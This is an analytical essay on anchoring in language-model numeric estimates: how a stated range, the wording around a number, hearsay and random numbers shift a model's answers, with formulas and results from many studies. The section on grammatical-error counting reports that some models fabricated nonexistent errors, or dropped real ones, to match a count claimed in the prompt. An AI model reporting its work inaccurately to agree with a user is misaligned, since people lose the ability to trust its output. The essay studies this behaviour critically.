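Suppose ten projects have accurate baselines of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90, 150, 240 and 450 hours. If the minimum and maximum each exert a pull of 0.1, the first nine answers become overestimates and only the last becomes an underestimate. The average rises from 110 to 138 hours, even though the two pulls are equally strong.

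Numbers in ordinary text have a similar skew. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77. On that curve, about four fifths of the numbers are 500 or less. This suggests that the ten projects are not unusual, though numbers in web pages are only a rough guide to the quantities people ask about.

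The size of the shifts in this example is less believable than their upward direction. The formula turns 5 hours into 54, and with a maximum of 5,000 it would turn 40 hours into 532. A distant bound probably has a weaker pull. Teovanović found that people's estimates moved about halfway to anchors 20%, 40% or 60% away from their first answer, but hardly any further when the anchor was 80% away. An estimate with a baseline of 40 in a range from 0 to 500 would still rise if the maximum's pull, relative to its distance, were eleven times weaker than the minimum's, because the maximum is 11.5 times as far away.

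Overestimates of small quantities also occur without a range. In a preliminary study in *AgentTime* (2026), the models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast how long their own runs would take. Both predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks, regardless of the actual time. This was close to the average for the Claude runs, 85 minutes, but about four times too high for the runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which averaged 18 minutes. *AgentTime* measures this tendency with a compression exponent β:

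log(predicted time) = α + β × log(actual time) + error

With a β of 1, a task that takes four times as long gets a forecast four times as long. With a β of 0.5, the forecast doubles, and with a β of 0 it stays the same. Low values of β produce overestimates for short tasks and underestimates for long ones, as does a pull towards the middle of a stated range.

Overestimates can also have more ordinary causes. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how long an engineer would need for work done with a coding agent. The prompt stated no range, but GPT-5's estimates were longer than people's in most of 34 comparisons. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggests several reasons, including that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had quit without complaining.

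### Averaging logarithms instead of hours

The direction of the shift also depends on the scale on which a model combines the numbers. If it works with ratios, logarithms replace the hours in the formula:

ln(estimate) = ln b + w₁(ln L − ln b) + w₂(ln H − ln b)

The minimum can't be 0 here, so take a range from 1 to 500. With a baseline of 40 and pulls of 0.1, this gives

3.69 − 0.37 + 0.25 = 3.57

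which is the logarithm of about 36. The answer falls, whereas averaging the hours themselves would raise it to 82. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is √(1 × 500), or about 22, so a 40-hour project is already above it.

On this scale, a seemingly harmless choice of minimum changes the answer a great deal. Raising the minimum from 0.1 hours to 10 hours moves the answer from 28 to 45, taking it above the baseline. On the ordinary scale, the same change moves the answer only from 82 to 83.

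People's estimates give some reason to consider a logarithmic scale. According to *Crowd control* (2020), raw estimates usually have a long tail of high values, while their logarithms are much more symmetric. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* describes an experiment in which people saw the geometric mean of others' estimates instead of the ordinary mean, on the grounds that people represent numbers logarithmically. But neither source shows how one person combines two bounds.

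The evidence that language models represent numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale comes mainly from their hidden states. Cacioli measured the distances between hidden states for different numbers, durations and lengths in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Logarithmic spacing fitted these distances better than even spacing in every layer tested. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports logarithm-like compression. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a simple probe of Mistral-7B recovered the logarithms of numbers almost perfectly on artificial examples, but much less accurately on numbers from scientific papers.

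However, the models may not have used this spacing. In Cacioli's tests, only one of the two main models compared approximate quantities about as precisely as people do. Both did no better than chance at comparing durations or distances, even though their hidden states for these were also spaced logarithmically. Changing the hidden states in early layers had the clearest effect on comparisons, but the logarithmic pattern was weakest in those layers.

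When models pick a number without estimating anything, their picks also seem closer to the ordinary middle of the range than to the logarithmic middle. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* describes two runs in which DeepSeek-R1's picks peaked at 5 and 7 for a range from 1 to 10, and at 3 for a range from 1 to 5. The logarithmic middles of those ranges are about 3.2 and 2.2. Because the model was not estimating anything, it remains unclear which scale applies when a range is stated for an estimate.

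### Uncertain models move further

The pulls can also vary from question to question. Owusu and Feldman tested this with 50 questions and six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models were a Llama and a Qwen, each in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers measured certainty by how concentrated a model's probabilities were on particular candidate answers. A model that puts 90% probability on one age for Gandhi at his death is certain by this measure, whether or not the age is correct. They measured the anchor's effect by total variation distance, which is how much probability moved between candidates. If 20 percentage points move from one age to others, the distance is 0.2.

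Less certain models were more susceptible to anchors, regardless of accuracy. Models that were confident but wrong resisted anchors just as well as models that were right. The strength of the link between uncertainty and susceptibility depended on how the model had been trained.

Total variation distance ignores direction, so an uncertain model might score high just because any change to the prompt changes its estimates. Owusu and Feldman checked for this by comparing the distance with the size of the shift in the average estimate, and found a correlation of 0.63. But this comparison also ignores the direction of the shift. The better evidence of anchoring is that 82.5% of the shifts were towards the anchor.

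*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of 0 on general knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the model practically repeated the anchor. An estimate for a real project usually falls between these cases, because the description gives some information but doesn't determine the answer.

In the two-pull formula, both pulls would be smaller when the model is more certain. Pulls of 0.02 raise a baseline of 40 hours to 48, and pulls of 0.3 raise it to 166. If the baseline was about right, a stated range should therefore do the most harm to estimates for projects the model knows little about.

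### Do high anchors pull harder?

Owusu and Feldman also conclude that high anchors affect models more than low ones do. If the same holds for bounds, the maximum's pull, w₂, is larger than the minimum's, w₁. With w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.15, the target for a range from 0 to 500 is 375 instead of the middle, 250. A baseline of 300 hours then rises to 315. With equal pulls of 0.1, it would fall to 290.

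Results were less consistent in the follow-up by Owusu and colleagues, which used 100 multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often the average estimate moved towards the anchor in each study.

| Model | First study, low anchor | First study, high anchor | Follow-up, low anchor | Follow-up, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 92% | 92% | 98% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 64% | 78% | 92% | 65% |
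| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 92% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 50% | 86% | 75% | 82% |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 84% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 90% | not tested | not tested |

In the first study, high anchors worked more often than low anchors in four of the six models. In the follow-up, low anchors worked more often in three of the four models, but high anchors still caused larger shifts in three of the four. In the instruction-trained Qwen model, for example, high anchors raised the average by 20% of the range of candidate values, while low anchors lowered it by 14%. The instruction-trained Llama model was the exception, with high anchors raising the average by 2% and low anchors lowering it by 6%.

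A larger shift doesn't necessarily mean a stronger pull, because the high anchor may be further away. In the follow-up's example question, the true answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49. A model that would otherwise answer correctly is therefore 12 days from the low anchor and 22 from the high one. If each anchor moved the estimate the same fraction of the way towards it, the upward shift would be 1.8 times as large as the downward one. That ratio is higher than in any of the three models that high anchors shifted more than low ones. On a logarithmic scale, the two anchors are almost equally far from 27. One question can't show that this explains the overall result, but it shows why the scale matters. Jhang's anchors are also further apart on the high side only on a linear scale, since for a true value of 40 they would be 60 and about 27.

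These models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. Each question had nine fixed candidate answers, so the average could never go above the highest candidate. That limit doesn't apply when a model writes its own number. Every prompt contained only one anchor, so neither study shows what happens when a low and a high number appear together.

Evidence from people is mixed as well. In Teovanović's study, high anchors moved estimates by 24.5% of the first answer on average, and equally distant low ones by 18.4%. Teovanović attributes the difference to a lower limit on the possible answers, at or near zero. An anchor 80% below the first answer is a fifth of it, while one 80% above is 1.8 times it. Onuki and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier work in which low anchors had the stronger effect.

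Results from people also may not carry over to the slot-machine prompts. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large anchoring effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when people saw a number without comparing it with the answer. The models in these two studies also made no comparison, yet their estimates shifted.

A minimum of 0 could have less influence than the low anchors in these experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the model sometimes rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. This happened on only 3% to 4% of the questions about invented quantities. If a model similarly disregarded the 0 in "Answer between 0 and 500", only the maximum would affect the estimate, and every estimate with a baseline below 500 would rise.

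### Observations that would separate the explanations

The versions of the formula make different predictions when one bound moves or when the baseline is near the top. In the table, the first and third columns of predictions use equal pulls of 0.1, and the second uses pulls of 0.05 and 0.15.

| Baseline and range | Equal pulls | Stronger pull from the maximum | Equal pulls on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
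| 40, range 1 to 500 | 82 | 107 | 36 |
| 40, range 1 to 1,000 | 132 | 182 | 38 |
| 40, range 10 to 500 | 83 | 108 | 45 |
| 300, range 1 to 500 | 290 | 315 | 178 |
| 450, range 1 to 500 | 410 | 435 | 247 |

If the two bounds pull equally, raising the maximum from 500 to 1,000 hours without changing the minimum would add 50 hours to the estimate for both a 4-hour project and a 400-hour one. If the model averages logarithms, each estimate would rise by only 7%. If it treats hours like a score on a rating scale, each estimate would roughly double. Comparing small and large projects can therefore distinguish these explanations even if the size of the pulls is unknown.

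Raising only the minimum, from 1 to 10 hours, moves the answer only from 82 to 83 on the ordinary scale, and a preference for round numbers could easily hide that change. On the logarithmic scale, the answer rises by about a quarter. A clear rise would be good evidence that the model uses the logarithmic scale, unless it took the new minimum as information about the project.

If the true value and the baseline are both 450 hours, near the top of the range, all three versions predict an underestimate. The estimate would rise only if the maximum pulled more than nine times as hard as the minimum, so a fall doesn't rule out a moderate preference for high numbers. A baseline of 300 hours tests for this preference better, because the estimate rises once the maximum pulls about one and a half times as hard as the minimum.

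## How does the wording around a number change its pull?

How strongly a bound pulls an estimate may depend on the words around the number as well as on the number itself. A prompt can present 500 hours as a limit on the answer, a fact about the project, a period to plan for or something a colleague said. Most of the experiments that compare such wordings use a single number, and one uses none, so they give only indirect evidence about the effect of a range like "Answer between 0 and 500."

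### A number stated as a fact about the task

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English and report the total. Each passage contained between 3 and 7 errors, according to a human annotator. There were five prompts:

- Blind asked whether the text had any grammatical errors.
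- Informed stated that the text contained errors, without a number.
- Anchored stated that it contained exactly N errors, where N was the annotator's count.
- Mislead-Over stated that it contained exactly N + 2 errors.
- Mislead-Under stated that it contained exactly N − 2 errors.

The numbers in Mislead-Over and Mislead-Under differ by 4, so dividing the difference between the reported totals by 4 gives an anchoring index. The other columns show how far the average total was above or below the annotator's count.

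| Model | Blind | Mislead-Under | Mislead-Over | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −1.7 | +2.0 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +2.0 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | −1.7 | +1.9 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.6 | −2.4 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −2.8 | −3.0 | −2.9 | 0.04 |

The GPT and Claude models repeated the exact inflated number in 93% to 100% of their answers, and the Gemini models never did. Giving the models the number mattered much more than telling them there were errors to find. Going from Blind to Informed changed each model's average total by less than one error.

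The effect of a stated number has to be judged against the model's answer without one. For a passage with 5 errors, GPT-5.4 typically answered about 12 when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt gave the count as 7, it answered 7. The stated count was too high, but it lowered the model's answer and made it more accurate.

Yang also computes a sensitivity index for each prompt:

sensitivity = |total with this prompt − total with Blind| / N

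For Mislead-Under, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the number in the prompt slightly more closely than GPT-5.4 did, with an anchoring index of 0.90 against 0.82. Yet the sensitivity index averaged 1.93 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.46 for Haiku. This index is large whenever the Blind answer is far from the number in the prompt, so GPT-5.4's score mostly reflects how badly it overcounted in its Blind answers. Its sensitivity was 1.63 even when the prompt gave the true count.

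The Gemini models' low scores are also hard to interpret. The models reported two or three errors too few with every prompt, and Yang notes that the data don't show whether the number had little effect on them or they generally tend to report few errors.

Some models matched the claimed number by changing what they counted as an error. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one with the Blind prompt. When the prompt claimed six, it listed the same error plus five that Yang considers spurious, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its list from eleven to two when the prompt claimed two.

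Even the correct number improved the models' totals more than their proofreading. In a second experiment, the models also wrote a corrected text for 83 of the passages. Going from Blind to Anchored raised the agreement between the totals by 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for the corrections by only 0.04.

It is unclear how much of this is anchoring. The prompt "This text contains exactly 7 grammatical errors. Please find and list all of them" comes close to telling the model to list seven errors, and Yang acknowledges that the models may have been following instructions or copying the number. A stated maximum constrains the answer much less, because a model that reads "at most 7" can report 5 without contradicting the prompt. An index of 0.8 or 0.9 therefore doesn't show how far a stated range would move the model's estimate.

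### A number built into the question

A number can also be part of the question itself, as in "How much of this project can be done in 30 hours?" rather than "How many hours will this project take?" In 2010, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared these two kinds of question among software professionals. One group first said how much they could finish in a week of 30 working hours, then estimated the effort for the rest. Their median estimate was 85 hours, compared with 220 hours for the group asked how many hours the project would take.

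In 2025, Çalıklı and Alhamed repeated the comparison with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*. They wrote 880 prompts, each with eight feature requests from an open-source project. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so the effect sizes may be different for current models. The table shows the median estimates in hours when the prompt gave the model the role of project manager.

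| Model | Ordinary question | 30 hours | 60 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4,000 | 150 | 220 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2,850 | 150 | 195 | 360 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000 | 135 | 180 | 300 |

Every time frame led to a far lower estimate than the ordinary question, and longer time frames led to higher estimates. The models were estimating the work left after the first period, so a longer period should have lowered the estimate. But GPT-4's estimate rose by 210 hours when the period grew by 90.

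This gives an anchoring index of 210 / 90, or 2.3, calculated from the medians because some of the indices that Çalıklı and Alhamed print don't match them. They interpret values above 1 as very strong anchoring. But an estimate that only moves part of the way towards an anchor can't change by more than the anchor does, so something else is probably affecting the estimates.

The models may have used the period as a unit of work. If a model tends to estimate that one or two of the eight features fit into the period, whether it lasts 30 hours or 120, the remaining features need several more periods, and the estimate grows with the period's length. GPT-4's median estimates fall from 5 to 3.7 to 3 times the period as the period gets longer. If its estimates had been consistent, making the period four times as long would have reduced this multiple to less than a quarter. GPT-4's index, calculated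 on logarithms, is 0.63.

The experiments don compare the estimates with the hours the work actually took, so we can't tell which question gave better estimates. The time frame may well have helped GPT-4, though. Çalıklı and Alhamed also gave the models the software professionals' task. GPT-4 answered 2,000 hours to the ordinary question and 120 after the question about 30 hours, and only the second figure is near the professionals' 220 and 85.

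The time frame also made the answers much more alike. For the ordinary question, the middle half of GPT-4's estimates ran from 2,000 to 5,000 hours. With a 30-hour period, most of its estimates were exactly 150. The differences between the three models shrank too, so someone who asked several models to check an estimate could easily mistake the effect of the question for agreement about the project.

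Wording without numbers also had a large effect. GPT-4's median answer to the ordinary question fell from 4,000 hours to 800 when the prompt made it a developer who would do all the work instead of a project manager whose developers would do it. In the prompt with the 30-hour period, asking for the total effort instead of the remaining effort raised GPT-4's median from 150 to 270 hours, still far below 4,000. If a test of stated ranges also changes other wording in the instruction, effects like these could hide the range's effect or be mistaken for it.

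A model has to use the 30 hours to answer the first part of the question, so these experiments are closer to the classic comparison questions than to a range that only sets the format.

### A statement from someone else

People usually give less weight to hearsay than to something they know. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The first prompt described a situation and asked for the probability that a statement about it was true. A second prompt added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The added sentences weren't numeric anchors, so this is evidence about how models weigh information in general.

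Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, each on 120 or 240 situations. With the "learned" wording, the probability moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. With "Someone said that", it moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the other two, the difference for gpt-oss-120b was 0.9 points and not significant, and the small model Qwen3.5-4B showed no reduction.

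The table gives the average change in probability for five of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Supporting sentence, learned | Supporting sentence, someone said | Opposing sentence, learned | Opposing sentence, someone said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
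| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | +16.1 | −17.3 | −17.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

Most of the movement in the estimates remained when the number came from an unnamed "someone". For gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, this wording reduced the movement by only about a fifth. More reasoning made no clear difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates moved 4.1 points less with hearsay at both low and high reasoning effort.

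The discount was also uneven, applying mainly to opposing sentences for gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but almost entirely to supporting ones for OLMo-2-7B. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If gpt-6.1-sol treated bounds the same way, attributing a range to someone else would weaken the minimum's pull more than the maximum's and could produce a higher estimate than an unattributed range.

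Hearsay sometimes moved the probability the wrong way. One situation involved two college football players during a game, and the added sentence was that the players were all 10 years old. A version of Google's open model Gemma 4 lowered the probability of the statement in question from 80% to 0% when the prompt presented this as something learned, but raised it to 100% when someone merely said it. The model seems to have dismissed the hearsay because it didn't fit a college game. In the seven models and settings that Jhang tested first, such reversals were consistently more common with "Someone said that". For gpt-6.1-sol, they rose from 9.2% of answers to 11.7%.

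An implausible maximum might similarly lose its influence, or even have the opposite effect, if the prompt attributes it to an unreliable person. This is a guess, because none of the added sentences stated a limit. The experiment also can't show whether the models gave hearsay the right weight, because the situations have a known direction of change but no correct probability.

### Four ways to write the same score

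Shalankin varied the wording around an actual anchor. Besides photographs marked "Rate this image as 8/10", three small models saw the same numbers in other wordings:

- "Score: 8/10"
- "Another person rated this 8/10"
- "8/10" alone.

"Score: 8/10" had the strongest effect. With this wording, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 8 for every photograph. Shalankin describes the wording as giving minimal context, but the prompt had asked for the rating in a field named "score". The printed line therefore looks like a completed answer, which the model could have copied. If that is the reason, a number will have more influence when its label matches the name of the requested field, as in "Hours: 500" for a field named "hours".

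A number generally changed the rating least when it was attributed to another person, particularly if the number was low. For Gemma-4-E4B, a printed 2 lowered the rating by 0.57 points after "Score:" but by only 0.28 when it was given as another person's rating. An 8 attributed to another person still had a moderate effect on the same model.

The bare "8/10" is the closest of the four wordings to an unexplained number. It significantly affected every model except Gemma-4-E4B, so whether an unexplained number changes an estimate seems to depend on the model.

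### The words "min" and "max"

The words for the limits could matter apart from the numbers. The clearest evidence comes from a mistake in reading code. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe how the open model Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Despite its name, "max" is only a number that the function multiplies by, not the largest possible result.

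Renaming the two inputs leaves the calculation unchanged, but it had a large effect on the explanation:

| Names of the two inputs | Answers that treated the first input as the upper limit |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text that reports these rates, using the first person as if Gemma were explaining its own behaviour ("I incorrectly summarize the output range because..."). The agent had edited the prompt and collected 30 new answers from Gemma for each version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each answer contained the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues then used such texts to train models to explain themselves.

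The rates are therefore measurements, not a model's impression of itself. They are rough. For example, 57% is 17 answers out of 30, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 73%. But the difference between 87% and 3% is too large to be chance. The names may create an expectation strong enough to override the arithmetic, but that is an interpretation of these rates, and Karvonen and colleagues don't treat such explanations as established.

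Neither name caused many mistakes alone. The mistake rate was 7% with only "max" and 17% with only "min", so Gemma seems to have responded to the pair, which suggests the two ends of a range. A code comment explaining what each input did only lowered the rate from 87% to 73%. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' "Explicit Max" prompt, which explained what the ends of a grading scale meant, did change how a judge used the scale.

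The case shows that the words "max" and "min" can lead a model to assume limits that the rest of the text contradicts, but not that they pull an estimate towards those limits. Gemma wasn't estimating an uncertain quantity; it mistakenly took "max" to mean the highest possible result. In a prompt that says "min 0, max 500", that reading is correct, and a model can accept it and still answer 40. The case also involves only one function and one model from 2025, which answered without a separate reasoning step.

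Comparing "from 0 to 500" with "min 0, max 500" would be useful because both permit the same answers. If the second wording led to higher estimates, the words would have an effect beyond that of the numbers.

### Which differences recur, and which depend on the model

Attributing information to another person weakened its influence in both experiments that tested this. Jhang found the effect for most models with plain sentences, and Shalankin generally found it with printed scores, but the influence didn't disappear in either case. This weakening is the best-supported effect of wording here, although neither experiment tested an estimate with a unit, such as hours.

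A number also tends to have more influence when the wording connects it directly to the answer. "Exactly 7 errors", "Score: 8/10" and a question about what fits into 30 hours all make this connection, and each had a large effect on at least some models. Huang and colleagues put the number of socks in a drawer before unrelated questions, which mostly didn't affect larger models. But these examples come from different tasks and models, and only Shalankin changed the wording while keeping the number and the task the same.

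The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. With identical prompts, Yang's anchoring indices ranged from 0.04 to 0.94. In Shalankin's main experiment, the printed number accounted for 18% of the variation in ratings for the most resistant of six models and 77% for the least resistant.

A model's resistance to a stated number on one task is weak evidence about how it will respond to a range on another, and it doesn't show that a company's models are immune. The two Gemini models hardly reacted to a stated number of errors, but the older Gemini 1.5 Pro more than doubled its estimate when the time frame went from 30 to 120 hours. In Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite moved further in response to new information than any other model, and it also discounted hearsay the most.

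In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering slightly reduced anchoring in five of seven models, but the overall reduction was not quite statistically significant.

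## Is a model that follows the range making a mistake?

A model might raise its estimate for the 40-hour project to 90 hours when the prompt includes "Answer between 0 and 500." Whether the increase is a mistake depends on how much can be inferred about the project from the 500.

### The argument from hints

Suppose a friend asks a tourist whether a taxi to the airport costs more or less than 900 in a currency the tourist has never used. The tourist would sensibly guess several hundred rather than 5 or 50,000, because people seldom put absurd numbers in their questions. Much of what psychologists call anchoring could be the same inference, with participants assuming that the experimenter chose a plausible number.

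Students in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study gave a median estimate of 800 miles for the length of the Mississippi when they were given no number first. The median was 300 miles among those who had first compared the river with 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had compared it with 2,000. The river is about 2,340 miles long, so the high anchor improved the estimates and the low one worsened them. Students who assumed the researchers had picked a sensible number were following a rule that works for most questions. It failed here because the researchers had taken their anchors from the extremes of other students' guesses.

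People rely on anchors most when they know least, as they should if they treat anchors as hints. The same researchers found that anchors had a large effect on estimates of how many babies are born each day, but a small effect on estimates of the distance from San Francisco to New York. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, links knowledge to weaker anchoring both in earlier studies and in a new preregistered study of 1,968 people.

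This doesn't prove that people are reasoning well. Insufficient adjustment predicts the same pattern, because more values seem plausible to someone who knows little.

A stated maximum is a better hint about which values are possible than a comparison question is. The person who writes "between 0 and 500" usually wants a usable answer, so they have a reason to choose a maximum that the true value won't exceed. But the maximum is a poor hint about where in the range the answer lies.

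### How far should an estimate move?

How far an estimate should move depends on what someone believed before seeing the range. Suppose a person thinks a value is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 100. Their best estimate, the average, is (10 + 100) / 2 = 55. If they learn that the value can't exceed 60, their estimate should fall to (10 + 60) / 2 = 35. If they learn only that the value lies between 0 and 1,000, they can't rule anything out and should stay at 55. Moving towards 500 would be a mistake, unless the range also signals what the person asking expects.

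A similar rule holds for beliefs of any shape. For a maximum H,

E[X] = P(X ≤ H) × E[X | X ≤ H] + P(X > H) × E[X | X > H]

The original estimate is a weighted average of the estimate for values up to H and the estimate for values above H. Learning that X is at most H removes the higher of these, so it can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. Likewise, a minimum can only raise an estimate or leave it unchanged, and a minimum of 0 leaves it unchanged because hours can't be negative. So 0 and 500, treated purely as limits, can't justify any increase.

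An increase is justified only if the choice of 500 is itself evidence about the project. Suppose the description fits a simple version that takes 30 hours, with a probability of 90%, and a complicated version that takes 130, with a probability of 10%. The estimate is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 130 = 40 hours. Suppose also that managers write a maximum of 500 for 60% of complicated projects and 20% of simple ones. Then

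P(complicated | 500) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

and the estimate should rise to 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 130 = 55 hours. If a company template puts 500 in every prompt, the number is equally common for both versions and the estimate should stay at 40.

An answer of 90 hours would require a 60% probability that the project is complicated. To justify that probability, managers would have to write 500 about 13.5 times as often for complicated projects as for simple ones. The figures are invented, but they show that a range can justify a small shift without justifying a large one.

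People don't treat limits purely as limits either. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with about 5,000 people, but stated the anchors as facts. Some people read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, and others read that it is lower than 45,500 feet. If people had used these numbers only as limits, the low number could only have raised estimates and the high number could only have lowered them. Yet people who read the low number gave lower estimates than people who read the high one, and the other three questions had the same result. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment but still clear.

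These people must have either taken the number as a clue to the rough size of the answer or moved their estimates toward it for no good reason. The experiment doesn't show which. In the city-distance experiment by Röseler and colleagues, similar hints had the opposite effect, as we would expect if people used them only as limits.

### Numbers that people know are random

The argument from hints can't explain a shift caused by a number that people know is random. This seems to have happened in the wheel experiment, since participants watched the wheel spin. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. It also describes an experiment in which Strack and Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States. The anchors 1215 and 1992 influenced the answers as much as 1905 and 1939 did, although hardly anyone could have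 thought 1215 was a serious suggestion.

In another of its examples, students had a few seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median estimate was 512. When the same numbers were in reverse order, the median was 2,250. Both products are 40,320, so the order gave no hint about the answer. The usual explanation is that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

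*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites a 2006 finding by Englich and colleagues that even experienced legal professionals moved their sentencing decisions towards random numbers. In one of the experiments, the participants had tossed dice themselves to get the number.

Later results are less consistent. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy products such as wine and a keyboard at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Students with higher digits were willing to pay much more. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012 and Ioannidis and colleagues in 2020 used dice rather than social security numbers and found little or no effect. However, their participants gave selling prices rather than buying prices, so the dice may not explain the different results.

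In a 1999 study by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of participants said that random digits were informative. These participants' answers followed the digits less closely than everyone else's did. If people were influenced by the digits because they mistook them for hints, we would expect the opposite.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found an overall effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after corrections for publication bias. For random numbers, the evidence pointed to a smaller effect or none. The most reliable human anchoring therefore comes from numbers that people could take as hints, though people sometimes make the mistake of shifting their estimates toward random numbers too.

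### Can models tell a random number from a reliable one?

Jhang tested this by attributing the same anchors to a random-number generator and to a reliable source, for 50 factual questions and six combinations of model and settings. The table gives the average anchoring index on the logarithmic scale, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
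| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

The random numbers barely changed the first two models' estimates, even though the prompt asked the models to compare the answer with each number. This can't be only because the models knew the answers, since the same numbers moved their estimates almost halfway when the source was reliable. This is good evidence that these two models respond to where a number comes from, as the argument from hints requires. The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support any conclusion.

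Jhang's results also suggest that a model can rely too much on a source. In a preliminary test, gpt-6.1-sol could already answer about 80% of the questions correctly. If that rate carried over to the main test, the model would have an index of about 0.2 if it adopted the source's figure only on the questions it could not answer. An index of 0.43 would then mean that it sometimes moved away from a correct answer. This is not clearly irrational, since people also change their minds when a reference book contradicts them.

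Some models are influenced by random numbers. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* put the words "Two dice were tossed, and their sum was" and a number from 2 to 12 before a description of a shoplifting case. The average sentence implied by the answers of Jev, an AI decision model, changed with the number, although a dice roll is irrelevant to the punishment. Jev also answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each, so a model that avoids tempting wrong answers on such puzzles can still be influenced by irrelevant numbers. In Owusu and Feldman's experiments, the small models' answers also usually moved towards a number from a slot machine.

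With a bare range, even a model that handled both of Jhang's wordings perfectly would have to guess where the maximum came from.

### Known facts and invented quantities

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose tested how much a model's knowledge matters, using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model answered general knowledge questions and similar questions about invented commodities, for which it could not have memorised an answer. Bose described the task as a study of anchoring in some prompts and as an ordinary estimation task in others. Bose also gave the model a cooperative persona, a sceptical one or none. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable answers.

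The median anchoring index was exactly 0 on the known facts in all six combinations of persona and announcement, and ranged from 0.90 to 1.01 on the invented quantities. Announcing the study raised the index for invented quantities slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01 with no persona. The sceptical persona lowered it only to 0.90 with no announcement.

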